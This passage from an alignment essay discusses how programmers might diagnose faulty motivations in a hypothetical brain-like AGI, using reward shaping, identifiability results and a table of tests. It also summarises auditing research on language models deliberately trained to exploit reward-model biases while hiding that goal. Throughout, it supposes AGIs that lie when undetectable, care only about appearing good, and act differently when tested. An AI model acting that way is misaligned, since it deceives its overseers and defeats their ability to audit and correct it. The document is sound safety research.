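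R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose R₁ is 3 for taking money and 0 for leaving it, whatever Joan feels. Let the potential be 10 when she is calm and 0 when she is distressed.

| Joan today | Action | Joan tomorrow | R₁ | R₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calm | Leave the money | Calm | 0 | −1 |
| Calm | Take money | Distressed | 3 | −7 |
| Distressed | Leave the money | Calm | 0 | 9 |
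| Distressed | Take money | Distressed | 3 | 3 |

R₂ looks like compassion because it gives −7 for upsetting Joan and 9 for letting her recover. Yet an AGI that maximises R₂ will take her money every day, just as it would with R₁. If she starts out calm, taking her money every day gives a total reward of 20 under R₂, and never taking it gives −10. Under R₁ the totals are 30 and 0. The gap is 30 in both cases because the added rewards and penalties cancel out over time.

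Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling, is guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour unless one knows more about the environment.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that ambiguity does no harm if every candidate leads to the same result in the intended use. Here it could do harm, because the two AGIs would behave differently if conditions changed. If both became less patient, with γ falling to 0.5, the first would keep taking money, while the second would leave a calm Joan alone and let a distressed Joan recover. Programmers who had only watched the patient versions could not have predicted this difference.

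### Bad values or bad understanding

These results assume that the AGI is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by its reward function R and its planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour π, mistakes included:

p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any reward function, one can define a planner (a way of turning rewards into actions) that produces that behaviour from that reward. An AGI that robs Joan might therefore want money and pursue it well, or want nothing and act from fixed habit. It might also want her to thrive but choose the worst action every time. In general, if a planner p and a reward function R fit the behaviour, so do −p and −R, which describe an agent that has the opposite wants and always acts against them.

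Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. The reversed pair needs a program of about the same length as the original, and the fixed habit is among the simplest explanations of all. They argue, without a proof, that the account most people would find reasonable is more complex, because it has to specify each of the agent's biases. An observer therefore needs assumptions that observation alone can't supply, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

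Recognition and response, two of the components that can fail in callous people, are hard to separate because a fault in either can lead to the same behaviour. If an AGI keeps embarrassing Joan, it may want her to be happy but mistake her embarrassed smile for pleasure. That would be a fault in its planner, in Armstrong and Mindermann's broad sense of the word. It may instead recognise her embarrassment but hardly care, which would be a fault in its wants.

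Programmers know more than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer. They wrote the learning algorithm, so they know it seeks reward rather than avoiding it. This rules out the reversed planner but not the misread smile.

### Evidence that narrows the possibilities

Whenever the AGI stole from Joan, it gained money and she became distressed, so the programmers could vary these one at a time to find out which one motivates it. They could give the AGI a chance to take money without Joan noticing, and then a chance to upset her for no gain. A greedy AGI would only take the money, while a spiteful one would also upset her.

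Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show how much such changes can reveal in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They study an agent that usually picks the best action but sometimes picks others, less often the worse they are. In Joan's case there are four rewards to find, one for each combination of her state and the AGI's action. The AGI's choices show only how often it takes money when she is calm and how often when she is distressed, so two of the four rewards could still take any value. Watching the AGI at a second discount rate would determine all four, except for a constant that could be added to every reward without changing the AGI's choices.

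This result assumes perfect data. The programmers would have to know the pattern of the AGI's errors and let it relearn under the new discount rate. Cao and colleagues also warn that small measurement errors can badly distort the answer if the two situations are too similar.

Programmers could also ask the AGI to choose between short episodes, though this works only if it answers honestly. Skalse and colleagues show that such comparisons are enough to determine the reward of everything that can actually happen, given unlimited data and a particular pattern of errors in the choices. If the episodes are single days that start with Joan calm, the AGI with R₁ would prefer taking her money (rewards of 3 against 0), while the AGI with R₂ would prefer leaving it (−1 against −7).

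**Forcing attention.** Meffert's psychopathic offenders responded more to other people's feelings when she told them to empathise. Programmers might go further and activate the AGI's concept of Joan's fear directly. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) cites a rough precedent in language models, where researchers found a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to truthfulness and improved the models' scores on a truthfulness test by strengthening it.

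One test is to remove the threat or the incentive and see whether the AGI's behaviour improves. If it treats Joan well once a dispute over a bill is settled, perceived hostility is a likely cause of the earlier mistreatment. If it treats her well once there is no money to gain from mistreating her, its concern for her may be real but too weak to outweigh a profit.

The programmers could inspect the AGI's internal representations to check whether the concept they labelled "fear" becomes active when Joan is afraid, and whether the AGI's reward then falls. If the concept stays inactive, the AGI isn't noticing or recognising her fear. If it becomes active and the reward hardly falls, the response is too weak.

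If programmers saved copies of an AGI throughout its training, they could test each copy to find out which fault came first. A psychologist can't do the same with Ross at 35, because there are no earlier copies of him to test.

Behaviour during training can still be ambiguous. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives the extra rewards of potential-based shaping with one that doesn't, but starts with matching expectations of how much reward each action will bring. The two behave identically throughout training under a broad range of conditions. To tell them apart, the programmers would have to look at the reward function and the starting values.

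The table applies these methods to the faults that Byrnes's proposal could produce. The procedure is inferred from his proposal, the mathematics and the experiments on people, and has not been tested.

| Fault | Test | Expected result if this is the fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misreads Joan's feelings | Compare the concept labelled "pleasure" with her own reports, including times when she smiles from embarrassment | The concept follows her smile and not her reports |
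| Doesn't count her as a person | Let it see and hear her instead of knowing her as an account number | It treats her better at once |
| Response too weak | Confirm that it notices and recognises her distress, then reduce the money at stake | It stops taking money only when the sum is very small |
| Treats her as an enemy | Offer a chance to upset her for no gain, before and after settling a dispute | It upsets her before the settlement but not after |
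| Sympathy without approval | Offer a way to make her happy that she has refused | It goes ahead anyway |
| Cares only about appearing good | Convince it that nobody can discover a particular lie | It lies, though it is honest when someone could check |
| Has learned to look away | Increase her distress in steps, then hold its attention on her; also test earlier saved copies | It helps with mild distress but ignores severe distress until its attention is held; earlier copies responded strongly |

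It would be unwise to stop testing at the first abnormal result, because a single result could mislead. Seeing Joan on a video call might improve the AGI's conduct because it now recognises a person, or because it knows that she can see what it does. The programmers could distinguish these explanations by letting it watch her when it believes that nobody is watching it. As in the toy model, a remedy can also work without correcting the original fault, and two mild faults can have the same effect as one severe fault.

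### Searching for a hidden goal

The closest thing to such a diagnosis so far is in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues published in March 2025. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), one team deliberately gave a language model a hidden goal, and other teams tried to work out what it was.

The goal concerned the reward model, a second model that scores a language model's answers during training. Reward models have biases. For example, one might overrate long answers, and a language model that exploited this would write at length even for someone who wanted a single sentence. The first team trained its model to exploit known biases like this one and not to reveal that it was doing so.

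The investigating teams tested the model's behaviour, examined its internal workings, and analysed its training data. Several identified both the goal and the particular biases. Their success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without access to them failed.

One team's failure is weak evidence, since its members may have been less skilled or less lucky. Still, the result suggests that a model's training records can reveal problems that don't show in its behaviour, much as social services files can reveal abuse that a teenager doesn't mention. The model's hidden goal was to do whatever its scorer favoured, which resembles the fault in the table of caring only about appearing good.

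*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) later broadened the test to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering deference to the user or a secret loyalty to a country. Asking the models directly does not reveal these behaviours. An automated investigator examined the models with various sets of tools. The most effective tools used other models to write many different prompts for the model being tested, which suggests that varying the inputs could help diagnose a fault.

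However, success depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from specially written documents were easier to expose than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and models were also harder to expose when they had been better trained not to confess. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites work on a similar problem, subtitled "Model organism interpretability strongly depends on training methodology". (In this field, a model organism is a model that researchers deliberately make faulty to study it.) So a method that finds planted faults might do much worse on a fault that arose by accident.

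*Spilling the Beans* trains models to report their own hidden goals. The method doesn't need the training data or access to the model's internal activity. It is also meant to reveal what the goal is, whereas a linear probe (a simple detector trained on internal activity) can only sort models into categories such as "has a bad goal" and "doesn't".

But a model's report about itself is only as accurate as its self-knowledge. An AGI that had learned to turn its attention away from suffering might sincerely report that it cares about Joan, because it never thinks about her long enough to notice that it doesn't.

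### Where the comparison with people fails

The programmers can read every line of their AGI's reward function, and they can retrain the AGI from the same starting point with one thing changed. Nobody can read the innate drives that Ross's genes gave him or rerun his childhood in that way. But the programmers can't directly read what the AGI learned. The labelled concepts give them a partial view, and only while the labels remain correct.

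Programmers would also lack a marker like anxiety to distinguish an AGI that always had a weak response from one that had learned to look away. They could build in something that worked like anxiety, but it would reflect the AGI's history only if they designed it to.

A psychologist calls Ross's response weak because most prisoners respond more strongly. The programmers would also have no ordinary group to compare an AGI with, so they would have to decide how strong its response ought to be. Human averages may be a poor guide because, as Byrnes points out in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, human drives operate in a human body and culture and at human speed. The same drives might produce different behaviour in a machine.

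The most serious difficulty is that an AGI may behave differently when people test it. Offenders also try to make a good impression, which is why PCL-R raters check the offenders' files. But an AGI could become much better than its examiners at telling a test from real life. The danger would be greatest if the AGI's fault were that it cared only about appearing good.

Byrnes is unsure how far human decency depends on a slight chance of getting caught. He cites Lee Kuan Yew as evidence that it need not, because Lee held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. If decency does depend on that chance, an AGI's good conduct while people can still catch it misbehaving is little evidence of how it will behave once they can't.

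No brain-like AGI exists, so nobody can try this scheme on one. Researchers could try a small part of it now by planting one of the faults in a simple learning program and asking a separate team to work out which fault it is.
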